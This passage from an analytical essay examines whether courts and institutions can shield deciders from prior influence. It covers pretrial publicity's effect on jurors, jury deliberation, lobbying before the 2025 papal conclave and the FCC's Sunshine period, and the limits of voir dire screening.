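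Daftary-Kapur and Penrod draw a stronger conclusion from their New York participants. They suggest that postponing trials may not help, because the bias was still there when the trial began 14 months after the shooting. But New Yorkers could keep reading about the case throughout those months, and many had probably seen coverage shortly before the trial. The study didn't include a group that had stopped seeing coverage 14 months before the trial, which it would have needed to test the effect of a delay.

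Judges' instructions have a poor record of countering pretrial publicity. In a second experiment with the chemical company case, Bornstein and colleagues found that a warning from the judge did not reduce the effect of publicity on verdicts. However, participants who received the warning both before and after the evidence saw the company as less culpable than those who received it only afterwards or not at all. This fits with the idea that much of publicity's effect occurs while jurors are listening to the evidence, since only a warning given beforehand can change how they hear it.

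Making the warning stronger can backfire. Locatelli (2011), in *Personal Beliefs and Public Print*, gave mock jurors standard instructions, a specific order to ignore publicity, or the same order with a reminder that publicity can be unreliable. Among people who had read that the suspect had confessed, the strongest version raised guilt ratings and guilty verdicts. They may have resisted being told what they could consider, or trying to suppress the thought may have brought it back. But when the article reported a criminal record, stronger instructions weakened its influence.

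The participants in the Sean Bell experiment also received standard New York instructions, and their bias persisted. Everyone received them, so we don't know how much greater the bias would have been without them. Studies of inadmissible evidence suggest that such instructions can help a little. According to Bakhshay and colleagues, a 2006 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues found that telling jurors to disregard evidence did not completely remove its impact.

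A federal court in Washington State made a video to teach jurors about implicit bias, meaning attitudes that affect people's judgments without their noticing. *Trial by Tabloid* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested the video on 330 students, who read about a murder case or about something else and watched the trial an average of nine days later. Reading about the case made students more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce the effect. The result is weaker evidence against training in general than against this video, which did not deal specifically with news coverage. Jones and colleagues suggest that a more tailored method might work.

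Courts also count on the trial to displace what jurors read. Some research suggests that it can, but only for certain kinds of publicity. In 1994, Otto, Penrod and Dexter showed people a two-hour edited tape of a trial. The trial evidence weakened the effect of publicity about the defendant's character, but not the effect of reports about his criminal record or of a neighbour's statements.

For thirty years, reviewers have doubted that courts can undo the effects of pretrial publicity on jurors. Kerr (1994), in *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors*, concluded that, with few exceptions, studies cast doubt on the value of delaying the trial, questioning jurors, instructing them and relying on them to correct one another. Ruva (2024), in *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions*, found that jurors who believe they can ignore what they have read are typically wrong,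 as are judges who believe they can restore a juror's impartiality.

### Discussion in the jury room

Deliberation gives jurors another chance to correct the bias. A juror who has not followed the news can point out that a supposed fact never came up at the trial, or that the evidence is weaker than another juror thinks. But deliberation can also magnify whatever leaning the jurors bring to it. According to Locatelli, Kalven and Zeisel found in 1966 that the majority at the start of deliberation prevailed in more than 90% of trials.

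A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that each of twelve jurors votes guilty on the first ballot with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a guilty majority, meaning at least seven votes, is

the sum of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k) for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of twelve. With p at 40%, the Boston rate after coverage that favoured the defence, the chance is 16%. With p at 62.8%, the rate after coverage that favoured the prosecution, it is 74%. A gap of 23 points between individuals becomes a gap of 58 points between juries.

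This overstates the danger for most real juries, because it assumes that all twelve members saw coverage with the same slant and that a majority for conviction always wins. The two experiments by Ruva and her colleagues tested both assumptions. In some of their juries, everyone had read the same kind of coverage. In the others, about half had read one kind and half had read another, or only unrelated stories.

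| Members of the jury | Woman accused of murdering her husband (2017) | Babysitter accused of killing an infant (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| All had read coverage against the defendant | Votes stayed close to where they started | Votes became more lenient and ended level with those of unexposed jurors |
| All had read coverage that helped the defence | 74% for acquittal before discussion, 84% after | Bias increased, and every jury acquitted |
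| Half had read coverage against the defendant, half were unexposed | Unexposed jurors moved towards conviction | Both halves became more lenient |
| About half had read coverage that helped the defence | Exposed jurors became less biased, with 64% for acquittal | Unexposed jurors moved towards acquittal |

Juries whose members had all read the same coverage generally kept or increased their bias. In mixed juries, members with opposed leanings could moderate each other's views, but jurors who had read nothing about the case also picked up bias from those who had. Keeping a newspaper from a juror therefore only partly protects her if she will deliberate with people who have read it.

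The bias towards conviction spread in the experiment on the husband's case, but the bias towards acquittal spread in the one on the infant's case. Ruva and Coy suggest that coverage blaming the parents was persuasive because it gave jurors another culprit. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results, so it needs testing with other cases.

The shift toward leniency is the strongest evidence in the table for relying on deliberation. Jurors who had read coverage against the babysitter became less willing to convict after discussion, regardless of who else was on the jury, and ended up no more likely to convict than jurors who had read no coverage. When whole juries had read such coverage, only 38% convicted, according to the University of South Florida. Ruva and Coy attribute the change to jurors reminding one another during deliberation that they must acquit if they have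 a reasonable doubt.

Discussion did not correct these jurors' picture of the case, however. Those who deliberated only with others who had read the same coverage rated the credibility of the babysitter and the parents with more bias than those on mixed juries. They voted more leniently because the law requires a high degree of certainty before a conviction. That rule cannot correct a bias towards acquittal, which grew in this experiment. A citizens' assembly has no such rule for which answer its members should give when they are in doubt.

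Ruva and Guenther likewise found that discussion did little to correct the underlying errors. Jurors interpreted the evidence as they had before and mistook news for testimony just as often. A 2021 experiment by Ruva and colleagues suggests one reason. Bakhshay and colleagues report that when a juror in that experiment brought up a fact from the news that was not part of the trial, other jurors corrected it less than half of the time. In experiments by Kerr and colleagues, deliberation increased the effect of publicity when the case was finely balanced and reduced it when the evidence clearly favored one side.

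Outside the courtroom, people may change their minds more while learning about an issue than while discussing it. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) followed a citizens' jury, a small group of citizens who study a public issue, as it considered an environmental question in Australia. Its members' attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer argue that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads, as they take in information and reflect on it.

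It is encouraging that the members changed their minds, because it shows that their earlier views were not fixed. But the experiments with mock jurors found that the main damage happens at the same stage, when people are interpreting what they hear. A group could therefore deliberate behind closed doors after most of the change in its opinions had already happened, influenced by whoever prepared the information and by what the members believed when they received it. Goodin and Niemeyer studied one group and one issue, and they did not test whether earlier beliefs distorted what the members learned. *Changing hats* (Hughes and Pollard, 2014), a review of public dialogues, adds that people are more likely to change their opinions on issues they have not already considered. If so, an assembly should find it hardest to shift the views its members have held longest.

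### Do real verdicts show the effect?

The participants in most of these experiments were students. They watched trials that lasted minutes, and their votes had no legal consequences. The longest trial in these experiments was the Sean Bell case, for which participants gave their verdicts individually at their computers.

Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar, thinks researchers have greatly exaggerated the effect of pretrial publicity. In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, he cites his 1999 research on federal murder trials. The conviction rate was the same in heavily covered cases as in cases with no coverage, and highest in cases with a little coverage. A later study of murder and bank robbery cases in three cities had similar results. However, convicted defendants tended to get longer sentences when their cases had more publicity.

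Bruschke also argues that experiments leave people too little time to forget. Real defendants often wait between six months and two years for trial, while mock jurors wait a week or two. The research on chatbots gives him some support, since about six-sevenths of the average shift in opinion had gone after ten months. But a long wait gives less protection if the press returns to the case as the trial approaches. His other example of forgetting is weaker. In a study by Neil Vidmar, people read three front-page stories that named a notorious drug dealer 17 times, and two weeks later only one person could recall the name. A juror who has forgotten a name may still recognise the man in court or remember what the stories accused him of.

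Equal conviction rates are hard to interpret because the press does not choose which cases to cover at random. Heavily covered cases may differ in the strength of the evidence. Their defendants may also have better lawyers, and Bruschke himself suggests that publicity can help a defendant get more resources. Judges may take more precautions in these cases, such as questioning each juror separately. Any of these differences could hide an effect of publicity or make one appear where there was none.

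How far the experiments apply also depends on the kind of case. Locatelli reports that Bruschke and a colleague found that about 46% of federal first-degree murder cases received no publicity, while one received 141 articles. Where coverage is heavy, it can be as one-sided as the material researchers write for experiments. Bakhshay and colleagues found that three-quarters of more than 1,800 newspaper articles about 20 California death penalty cases contained negative information, half contained sensational descriptions of the crime, and only 19% contained anything positive about the suspect.

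Experiments can establish that publicity can change verdicts, and court records can show how often convictions follow it. But as Kerr acknowledges, such research cannot prove that publicity will bias the jury in any particular trial. To find out whether it did, someone would have to rerun the trial with jurors who had never seen the news.

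## Where does lobbying go when the last stage is closed to it?

Journalists can bias a jury without meaning to, but some people deliberately try to persuade cardinals and regulators and know the date on which their access ends. Critics of final-phase isolation expect those people to make their case earlier instead. This shift, called displacement, is separate from persistence, which means that earlier influence still affects what a decider believes on the day of the vote. Either can happen without the other. Jurors may remember months of news that nobody timed to avoid sequestration, and a campaign may move its advertising to the last day before an election silence even if the effect fades within days.

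Evidence that people lobby early is therefore not enough to show that closing the last stage moved their lobbying there, since they might have lobbied early anyway. Showing this requires comparing what they did with what they would have done if the last stage had stayed open.

### Who chose the electors

Long before anyone in Rome discussed candidates in 2025, Pope Francis had appointed 108 of the cardinals who could vote for his successor, according to *Pre-conclave* (Loria, 2025). With 133 cardinals voting, a two-thirds majority was 89, so his appointees could have elected a pope without any other votes.

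Francis also influenced who was available to choose. He made Robert Prevost, an American missionary, a bishop in Peru, then brought him to Rome to run the department that advises the pope on new bishops. There Prevost worked with cardinals from across the world. According to Lamb (2026), in *How Pope Leo was elected*, Gerard O'Connell and Elisabetta Piqué, Vatican journalists who wrote a book about the election, conclude that Francis had Prevost in mind as his successor. The promotions are public facts, but O'Connell and Piqué, long-standing friends of Francis, inferred his intention.

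Francis's appointments of cardinals are the most durable kind of earlier influence, but they aren't a case of influence moving to an earlier stage because the conclave is closed. Popes would appoint cardinals even if the conclave were open.

### Sixteen days in Rome

Francis died on 21 April and the conclave began on 7 May. In that interval, John Paul II's constitution bans pacts over votes but allows cardinals to exchange views. It also forbids them to agree in advance on what one of them will do as pope, and voids all such promises, even those made under oath. It urges them not to let friendship, dislike or the media guide their choice, but sets no penalty if they do. So a cardinal may tell another over dinner that a third would make a good pope, as long as nobody promises anything.

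The general congregations were the formal place for cardinals to exchange views. The Vatican journalist John Thavis told the National Catholic Reporter that these meetings let cardinals identify candidates and, to some degree, lobby for them. In 2013, Jorge Mario Bergoglio gave a four-minute speech there that reputedly secured his election as Pope Francis.

Cardinals over eighty had a special reason to use the congregations, because they could not enter the conclave. On 29 April, 183 cardinals attended and 124 of them were electors, so nearly a third had no vote. One of these non-voters, 83-year-old Cardinal Beniamino Stella, may have affected the result by accident. He supported Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, and attacked one of Francis's major reforms in a speech. According to O'Connell and Piqué, the speech damaged Parolin, who was then a front-runner.

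Cardinals discussed names more directly at private meals. The Vatican journalist John Allen told Loria that many preferred to eat out of sight, in colleagues' apartments or at the headquarters of religious orders, where they asked questions like "What do you think of so and so?"

Wealthy American business leaders and conservative activists from outside the Church's hierarchy also entertained cardinals in Rome in the last days before the conclave, and served $100 bottles of wine at some gatherings, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2025). In *‘Maga Catholics’ Are Gaining Ground In The US*, Conroy (2025) contrasted the cardinals' coming isolation with the days before it, when various cardinals had probably received sudden dinner invitations. This looks like lobbying displaced to the days when cardinals could still be reached.

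But the dinners have other explanations. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Tries to Sway Pope Vote* (2025) notes that the funeral and the meetings before the conclave coincided with an annual fundraising drive, which had already brought many conservative Catholics to Rome. The period before a conclave is also one of the few times when most of the world's cardinals are in one city. A donor who wanted to meet them would have gone to Rome that fortnight even if the electors had kept their phones during the voting. The cardinals over eighty are better evidence that closing the final stage moves influence earlier, because the rules exclude them from that stage, although they too would probably have spoken at the congregations anyway.

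### How support for Prevost formed

Electors who reveal what happened in a conclave risk excommunication, so the published accounts come from cardinals who spoke guardedly or from anonymous sources.

Cardinals speaking on the record agree that many of them barely knew Prevost. Cardinal Pablo Virgilio David of the Philippines said he had not even known Prevost's name, according to The Irish Times' *Inside the conclave* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report based on interviews with more than a dozen cardinals. Cardinal Jean-Paul Vesco of Algiers heard people mention Prevost as a candidate, talked to him on the sidelines and then asked people who had worked with him about him. Cardinal Timothy Dolan of New York was surprised at how many colleagues asked him whether he knew "this Roberto Prevost", according to Axios' *Why the conclave elected Robert Prevost, now Pope Leo XIV* (2025). Shortly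 before the conclave, Cardinal Joseph Tobin of Newark told Prevost that the other cardinals might ask him to become pope.

The cardinals remember Prevost's speech at the congregations differently. Vesco could not recall what Prevost had said, and Cardinal Juan José Omella of Spain thought the speech was like everyone else's. Electors who spoke to Religion News Service, some anonymously, also remembered little of it, and one was more impressed by how Prevost behaved in small groups, according to Anabaptist World's *Inside the conclave*. But Cardinal Giuseppe Versaldi, who at 81 was too old to vote, told the National Catholic Reporter that he and others had admired the speech, and an unnamed Latin American cardinal also praised it. All of them spoke after the election, when people can easily remember a winner's speech as better than it seemed at the time.

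The sources conflict more seriously over whether anyone campaigned. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago said that nobody, including Prevost himself, tried to promote Prevost. The Religion News Service report also has no "kingmakers or campaigners", but it describes American cardinals who promoted him early on. The Irish Post's *How the conclave voted in Pope Leo XIV* goes further and says that Dolan worked for Prevost's election "with considerable determination", but it doesn't name a source.

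The National Catholic Register's *Cardinals' Voting Patterns Emerge as Leo XIV Is Welcomed* contains the most specific denial. It reports that Prevost did no lobbying before the conclave, and it contradicts Italian reports that he had visited Cardinal Raymond Burke, a prominent American conservative, in his apartment during the congregations. The Register names no source for the denial, and the Irish Post names none for its claim about Dolan. They can both be right, since a candidate's friends can speak for him even if he stays silent.

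Some of this conflict is over what to call these conversations. Vesco said he was doing his job when he asked around about Prevost, and Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington described the whole process as discernment, not politics. A political scientist watching them might have called the same conversations the start of a campaign.

Journalists also had an influence, although the evidence comes from the journalists themselves, who are not neutral judges of how much their articles mattered. Piqué wrote an article reporting that Francis had not wanted Parolin to succeed him. According to the National Catholic Reporter, she and O'Connell say the article circulated among Latin American cardinals who had assumed Francis did want Parolin, and that those cardinals then considered someone else. The two journalists also believe their reporting of Stella's speech hurt Parolin.

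### What changed after the doors closed

Prevost gained most of his votes after the first ballot, which suggests that lobbying before the conclave had not settled the matter. O'Connell and Piqué report that more than twenty cardinals had quietly identified him as the best candidate, that he received between 20 and 30 votes on the first evening, and that he won the next afternoon with 108. If these figures are right, between 72% and 81% of his final support came after isolation had begun.

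The figures come from unnamed sources, and other unnamed sources contradict them. O'Connell puts the conservative Cardinal Péter Erdő of Hungary first on the opening ballot, with nobody above 30 votes. The cardinals who spoke to Religion News Service gave Parolin between 40 and 50. But in both accounts Prevost started far short of a majority, so most of the movement towards him must have happened inside the conclave.

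What moved the votes is less clear. Cardinal Vincent Nichols of Westminster said that the electors discussed individual candidates once they were back at their guest house, which was "what we're supposed to do". But Cardinal Louis Sako of Baghdad remembered the first dinner as a conversation about Ukraine, Gaza and Church affairs, with nothing about the conclave, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2025). Sako was sitting with Prevost, though, and nobody was likely to discuss Prevost's chances in front of him. Every elector could also see from the ballots who was gaining support. Chance played a part too, if O'Connell and Piqué are right that Erdő's voice weakened as he read out the votes on the first evening, and that Prevost impressed people when he did the same job the next morning.

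The conclave keeps outsiders away from the electors but leaves the electors free to persuade one another. Earlier relationships still mattered in those conversations. Cardinal Gerhard Müller of Germany, a critic of Francis, asked Latin American cardinals about Prevost and heard that he was not divisive. They could answer because they had known him for years. Prevost's past could therefore help him with Müller even if no one had lobbied Müller before the doors closed.

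### Why the FCC changed the start of its closed week

At the FCC, the people shut out of the last stage are professional lobbyists, who should adapt to a deadline faster than anyone. Until 2011, this closed stage, the Sunshine period, began when the agency released its agenda. The FCC explained in a 2010 notice that the hour of release varied unpredictably. On the day, lobbyists could not tell how long they could keep talking to commissioners, and staff could not easily establish afterwards whether a meeting was held before or after the release.

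Starting the period on the following day solved both problems. It also gave everyone a known last day for final arguments, which the FCC counted as an advantage. So the agency expected some lobbying to happen earlier and allowed for it. The FCC relied on comments from companies, local officials and consumer advocates, and its order does not include the number of meetings held on the last open day, before or after the change.

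Comparing the number of recorded meetings before and after 2011 would not settle the question, because the same order began requiring lobbyists to report every private presentation. Previously they had to file a notice only if they had raised new facts or arguments, so a company could repeat its case to all the commissioners without leaving a record. The number of notices would have risen even if there had been no more meetings than before. The FCC acknowledged that under the old rule it was "impossible to know with certainty who is making ex parte contacts".

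The newer records would allow a better test. Each notice lists who took part and what they discussed, usually in a searchable file. Researchers could count the meetings in the last days before each closed period and compare them with meetings on matters that commissioners decide without a public meeting, which have no closed period. If meetings cluster shortly before the decision in both groups, the approaching decision explains the clustering. If lobbyists come earlier only when a closed week is approaching, that would be evidence of displacement. The comparison would still be imperfect, because matters that reach a public meeting may be more contentious.

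Lobbying can continue during the closed week if commissioners or staff invite it. NTCA, a telecommunications trade association, told the FCC that these late conversations are often the most revealing because they show where decision-makers see gaps in the record.

### Lobbying before there is a proposal

Other researchers have looked much earlier, at the months before an agency publishes a proposed rule. Susan Webb Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) studies private contacts as a way of getting issues onto an agency's agenda or keeping them off it. Kimberly Krawiec's *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) examines meetings and letters about the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account. Financial firms and their representatives dominated the meetings regulators held before proposing the rule.

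Both works are good evidence that important lobbying happens early, but neither shows that closing the late stage caused this. The later stage was still open to written comments, which anyone can normally send after an agency publishes a proposal. Lobbyists also have a simpler reason to come early, since an agency can change an unpublished text without explaining why but finds it harder to retreat from a proposal it has published and defended. To show that closing the late stage moves lobbying earlier, a study would have to compare similar rules with and without a ban on late contact.

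### How much would a lobbyist lose?

A small model shows what is at stake if lobbying does move. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it do not come from observing lobbyists. Suppose that a lobbyist divides a budget B between early spending x and late spending y, and that her influence on the decision is

r√x + √y

where r is the retention of early influence. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so she has to spend four times as much at one stage to double her influence there. While both stages are open, she does best when the last pound spent early buys as much influence as the last pound spent late. This happens when x = Br²/(1 + r²), and her total influence is then √(B(1 + r²)). If the late stage closes, she spends everything early and gets r√B. The share of her influence that remains is

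r/√(1 + r²)

The table applies this to four values of r, based on the results of the chatbot experiments.

| Time between early lobbying and decision | Retention (r) | Share of budget spent early while both stages are open | Influence left after the late stage closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 0.94 | 47% | 68% |
| One week | 0.80 | 39% | 62% |
| One month | 0.39 | 13% | 36% |
| About ten months | 0.15 | 2% | 15% |

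In every row, the lobbyist moves her whole late budget to the early stage but keeps only part of her influence. Early spending rises most where closing the late stage reduces her influence most, so a rush of early lobbying is a poor sign that a closed period has failed. With r at 0.94, the closure roughly doubles early spending, and she keeps about two-thirds of her influence. With r at 0.15, early spending rises about 45-fold, and she keeps less than a sixth.

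The first row depends heavily on the square roots, which give each stage its own diminishing returns, so losing a stage reduces influence even when almost nothing fades. If early and late spending were interchangeable apart from fading, so that influence was √(rx + y), closing the late stage would leave a fraction √r of the influence, or 97% in the first row and 39% in the last. Which version is more accurate depends on whether a late meeting can do something that an early one cannot, such as answering a rival's newest argument.

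The model also assumes that the lobbyist knows when the stage will close, spends the same total whatever happens, and has no opponents. With opponents, the result could be quite different. If two equally skilled sides each lose a third of their influence, the balance between them stays the same, and perhaps the decision does too. r could also be above 1, since an argument that staff write into a draft may have more influence than the same argument made to a commissioner the day before the vote. With r at 1.5, the lobbyist would keep 83% of her influence after the late stage closed.

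### Is earlier lobbying any better?

Closing the last stage may be worthwhile even if it only makes lobbying happen earlier, because opponents have more time to answer an early claim. On 1 May, six days before the conclave, an Italian newspaper reported that Cardinal Parolin had needed medical help after a sudden drop in blood pressure. The Vatican's spokesman denied it the next day, as did a Colombian cardinal too old to vote, according to Religion News Service's *Rumors swirl about Parolin as cardinals meet pre-conclave* (2025). The denials may not have undone all the damage, but they reached the cardinals' meetings days before the first ballot.

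Early lobbying is also easier to record, at least at the FCC, where lobbyists normally have two business days to file a notice that rivals can read and respond to. An association of local telecommunications officials argued that fuller notices would especially help organisations with little money to take part.

The FCC has preferred to require disclosure of private contacts rather than ban them at more stages of the process. In 1978 it considered banning them from rulemaking altogether and decided against it. In 2011 it rejected a proposal to forbid private presentations until the parties had answered each other's written comments. The agency said such limits could keep it from learning about new issues, and it doubted they would guarantee an end to secret contacts.

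But lobbying that moves earlier can end up at a stage with weaker rules, so it does not necessarily become more open. The FCC allows people to lobby privately without disclosing it in a class of exempt proceedings, which generally includes requests that the agency propose a new rule. Discussions of how to settle a case can also go undisclosed, under one of the few exceptions that remained after the 2011 reform, according to *FCC Implements Revisions to Ex Parte Lobbying Rules* (Fedeli, 2011). A notice must list everyone who attended a meeting, but the FCC put off deciding whether lobbyists should also have to reveal whose interests they represent.

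In Rome, conversations in private apartments left no record, and an elector who was not present could not answer what was said there about his preferred candidate.

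## Does questioning jurors before they serve remove the biased ones?

Besides isolating jurors, courts use voir dire before a trial to remove prospective jurors who cannot be impartial. If this works, it answers premise 2 in a way that no blackout can, because it keeps the people most influenced by what they have already heard off the jury, rather than relying on that influence to fade. But the court has to identify those people first, and it does so mostly by asking them.

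### How a court picks a jury

Some courts start with a written questionnaire. Before the trial of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, the Boston Marathon bomber, the prosecution and defence jointly proposed a form with 100 questions, according to *The Sixth Amendment’s Catch-22* (2026), an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review Online. The questions covered how much news people followed and when, and whether they had posted about the bombing. Kistler reports in *Twitter Taint* (2024) that the judge called back fewer than a fifth of the pool based on these forms.

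The judge or the lawyers, depending on the place, then question prospective jurors aloud, either as a group or one at a time. The average time to pick a jury ranges from under 30 minutes in South Carolina to over 10 hours in Connecticut, according to *When All Eyes Are Watching*, which draws on a survey by the National Center for State Courts.

Lawyers then have two ways to remove people. In a challenge for cause, a lawyer gives a reason why someone cannot be impartial. Van Dyke explains that these challenges are unlimited, but the judge must agree with each one. A peremptory strike needs no reason and no approval, but each side has only a few, and lawyers may not use them to exclude people because of their race or sex. Neither side can choose the jurors it wants. The *2026 Voir Dire College Materials* (2026), training notes for defence lawyers, advise them to spend the questioning looking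 for people to remove.

### What the law asks of a juror

Having an opinion about the case does not disqualify a juror. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961) that it is enough if the juror can "lay aside his impression or opinion" and decide on the evidence presented in court. The Court thought a stricter test would be impossible to meet, because an important case interests almost everyone nearby who is fit to serve. In *Patton v. Yount* (1984), it upheld a conviction although all but two of the 163 people in the jury pool had heard of the case.

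Irvin's own jury failed even this test. Six people had been murdered around Evansville, Indiana, and the prosecutor and police announced that Irvin had confessed. Newspapers carrying the story went to about 95% of homes in the county where he was tried. Over four weeks of questioning, the judge removed 268 of the 430 people in the pool because they had fixed opinions about Irvin's guilt. Eight of the twelve jurors who served thought he was guilty, but all eight said they could still be impartial.

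The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction. It accepted that the jurors were sincere when they said they would be fair, but thought that people often say this because they have to answer in front of others. It also wrote that an opinion, once formed, "unconsciously fights detachment". Psychologists later found much the same in experiments.

Irvin could show that his jurors were biased because they had admitted their opinions. In *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered jurors who had not admitted to any opinion. Dawud Mu'Min, who was serving 48 years for murder, escaped from a prison work crew and killed a shopkeeper. His lawyers gave the judge 47 newspaper articles, including reports of the earlier murder and of a confession to the new one, and proposed 64 questions for prospective jurors. The judge refused to ask the questions about what they had read.

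Instead, the judge asked 26 people as a group whether they had heard about the case, and 16 said that they had. He then asked four questions about whether this would affect their impartiality. In two of them he asked whether "anyone" could not be impartial, so a juror could answer by keeping quiet. One person said that he could not be impartial, and the judge removed him. The judge then questioned people in groups of four, and asked those who had heard of the case whether they had formed an opinion. Eight of the twelve jurors who convicted Mu'Min had read or heard something about him, and none had admitted to an opinion.

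The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the judge did not have to ask what the jurors had read. It left an exception for cases in which refusing to ask would make the trial fundamentally unfair. The Court reasoned that the judge would have to question jurors one by one, because otherwise each juror's answer would tell the others what was in the news. Written answers would avoid that, but the judge could not watch the juror's manner. The Court agreed that the answers would help lawyers use their peremptory strikes, but said the Constitution does not guarantee those strikes. These reasons do not show that the jurors' assurances were accurate.

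Skilling v. United States (2010) concerned the trial of Jeffrey Skilling, who had run Enron, in Houston, where the company's collapse had cost many people their jobs or savings. A third of the prospective jurors had lost money or work because of Enron, and two-thirds showed some leaning towards conviction, according to Kistler, who takes the figures from Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion. The majority upheld the trial court's choice of Houston, citing the city's size, the mostly unemotional coverage, the four years that had passed and the jury's decision to acquit Skilling on some charges. It also relied on the jurors' questionnaires, in which all of them had said they could decide on the evidence.

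Tsarnaev's trial seemed likely to test the exception. Of the 1,373 people in the jury pool, 68% already believed that he was guilty. The trial judge would not ask them what they had learned about the case, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that he should have. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2022 because the appeals court had left too little to the trial judge's discretion. Tsarnaev's lawyers argued mainly that his older brother had coerced him into the attack, which mattered to whether he should be executed. A juror's belief about the brothers' roles could therefore harm his case more than her belief in his guilt, and asking whether she had an opinion on guilt would not uncover it.

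Judges may still ask what jurors have read, and some appeals courts expect more than a juror's promise to be fair. In *United States v. Beckner*, the Fifth Circuit described a procedure in which the judge asks jurors who saw the coverage how it affected them, then decides independently whether it has tainted them.

### Can judges and lawyers tell who is biased?

In 1991 Norbert Kerr and colleagues tested this with experienced judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The judges and lawyers assessed recordings of mock jurors answering questions and said whom they would remove. Some of the mock jurors had seen damaging publicity. The researchers could then compare the verdicts of the jurors whom the judges and lawyers would have removed with those of the jurors they would have kept.

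The removals did not help. Mock jurors who admitted they might find it hard to disregard the publicity were no more likely to convict than those who did not. The jurors the professionals removed were as biased as those they kept. Even after challenges for cause and peremptory strikes, the remaining jurors did not reach the same verdicts as people who had never seen the publicity. The Jury Expert, a journal for trial consultants, notes that the professionals went beyond jurors' own assessments of their bias and still could not pick a more impartial jury.

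One objection is that they had to work from recordings and could not ask their own questions. A lawyer with more time might find out more. In a 1990 doctoral dissertation, *In search of the fair jury*, Dexter asked whether longer questioning could remedy the effect of publicity. In a 1992 study, Dexter, Brian Cutler and Gary Moran found that longer questioning did not reduce the effect.

Two experiments from over thirty years ago are limited evidence about a practice that courts use every day. *Judging Bias*, a study of how judges rule on challenges for cause, notes that researchers have rarely studied these rulings, and cites the experiment by Kerr and colleagues as the only one on the effects of publicity. More recent work on jurors' self-assessments supports the same conclusion, but it does not test what a skilled lawyer can discover.

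Screening also has to be very accurate to produce an impartial jury from a heavily exposed pool. Suppose that a share b of the pool is biased, and that questioning removes a share s of the biased people and a share f of the unbiased ones. The biased share of those left is then

b(1 − s) / (b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

If s and f are equal, as Kerr and colleagues' results suggest, the formula still gives b, no matter how many people the court removes. The table shows what happens when 60% of the pool starts out biased and the court draws twelve jurors at random from a large group of people who remain.

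| Biased people removed (s) | Unbiased people removed (f) | Biased share of those left | Expected number on a jury of 12 | Chance that no juror is biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 7.2 | 0.002% |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 5.5 | 0.07% |
| 80% | 10% | 25% | 3.0 | 3% |
| 96% | 0% | 6% | 0.7 | 50% |

Bias is a matter of degree, so this division into biased and unbiased people makes the task look simpler than it is. A jury can also reach a fair verdict with a biased member on it. But even the filter in the third row, which is far better than any that anyone has demonstrated, would leave three biased jurors on an average jury.

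### Why people misjudge their own impartiality

A juror who says she can be fair is predicting how her mind will work during a trial she has not seen, and such predictions can be poor. In a 1975 experiment by Sue and colleagues, publicity more than doubled the rate of guilty votes among mock jurors who had said they could be impartial. A 2019 study by Yokum and colleagues, cited by Bakhshay and colleagues, excluded people who said they were biased or were unsure. Among the rest, those who had read damaging articles were still significantly more likely to convict than those who had read irrelevant ones, and people's diagnoses of their own bias did not correlate with their actual bias.

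Publicity seems to influence jurors largely by changing how they interpret evidence. A juror questioned before the trial has not yet heard the evidence, so even an honest one could misjudge how publicity will affect her.

People also say what the setting seems to demand. In *Irvin*, the court blamed the presence of other jurors, but the judge's presence may matter too. In *Judge- Versus Attorney-Conducted Voir Dire* (1987), an experiment with 116 citizens eligible for jury service, people questioned by a judge were less candid and changed their answers almost twice as often as people questioned by a lawyer. The experimenters attributed this to pressure to tell a judge what people think the judge wants to hear. If so, judges, who have the most authority to remove biased jurors, are badly placed to get honest answers from them.

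Others may forget the opinions they once expressed. Kistler describes an Oklahoma case in which a prospective juror had written on Facebook six months earlier that the defendant should spend time in prison, and did not seem to remember it. Searching prospective jurors' public posts can catch this, but only if they posted their opinions.

Bakhshay and colleagues argue that courts should ask prospective jurors what they have seen and heard about the case instead of asking them to assess their own bias. The judge could then decide whether that exposure was too damaging. This is an improvement, since people can report reading about a confession more reliably than they can report its effect on them. The judge, unlike the juror, would also know if the court had excluded the confession from evidence. Kistler would give defendants a right to such questions as a last resort, when emotional and plainly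 prejudicial coverage has spread so widely that moving the trial would not help.

But knowing what a juror has read does not show how it affected her. Kerr and colleagues found that professionals were poor at judging that effect. If they could not tell which of the people who had seen damaging coverage were biased, the safe course would be to remove them all, and in a famous case that might be nearly every potential juror.

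### What judges say in reply

Judges defend this questioning on the grounds that a trial judge sees the juror speak and can notice hesitation or evasion that a transcript leaves out. The judge at Mu'Min's trial removed one woman because she wavered over whether she could keep an open mind, and another because she was not frank about her feelings towards Muslims and defence lawyers. Jurors also swear to keep an open mind, and then hear the evidence and the lawyers' arguments. On this view, voir dire needs to remove only the people whose minds are closed, because the trial can overcome any leanings the other jurors have.

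The two removals show that watching people can catch some kinds of bias, but it is less likely to catch someone who is biased and confident. Plaintiff Magazine describes a study in which judges and lawyers considered whether particular jurors should be excused. The judges were more likely to believe a juror was impartial when the juror sounded more confident, but the lawyers were not. If jurors' own assessments of their bias are unrelated to their actual bias, a juror's confidence is a poor guide for the judge.

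The oath has a similar weakness. It can stop a juror from lying or from openly basing her vote on a newspaper story, but she cannot keep a promise to ignore an influence she doesn't notice. The mock-jury experiments included trial evidence, and publicity still changed the verdicts. Skilling's partial acquittal is better evidence for the courts' view, because it suggests that his jurors considered the charges separately. But it does not show that they would have convicted him on the same charges without the publicity.

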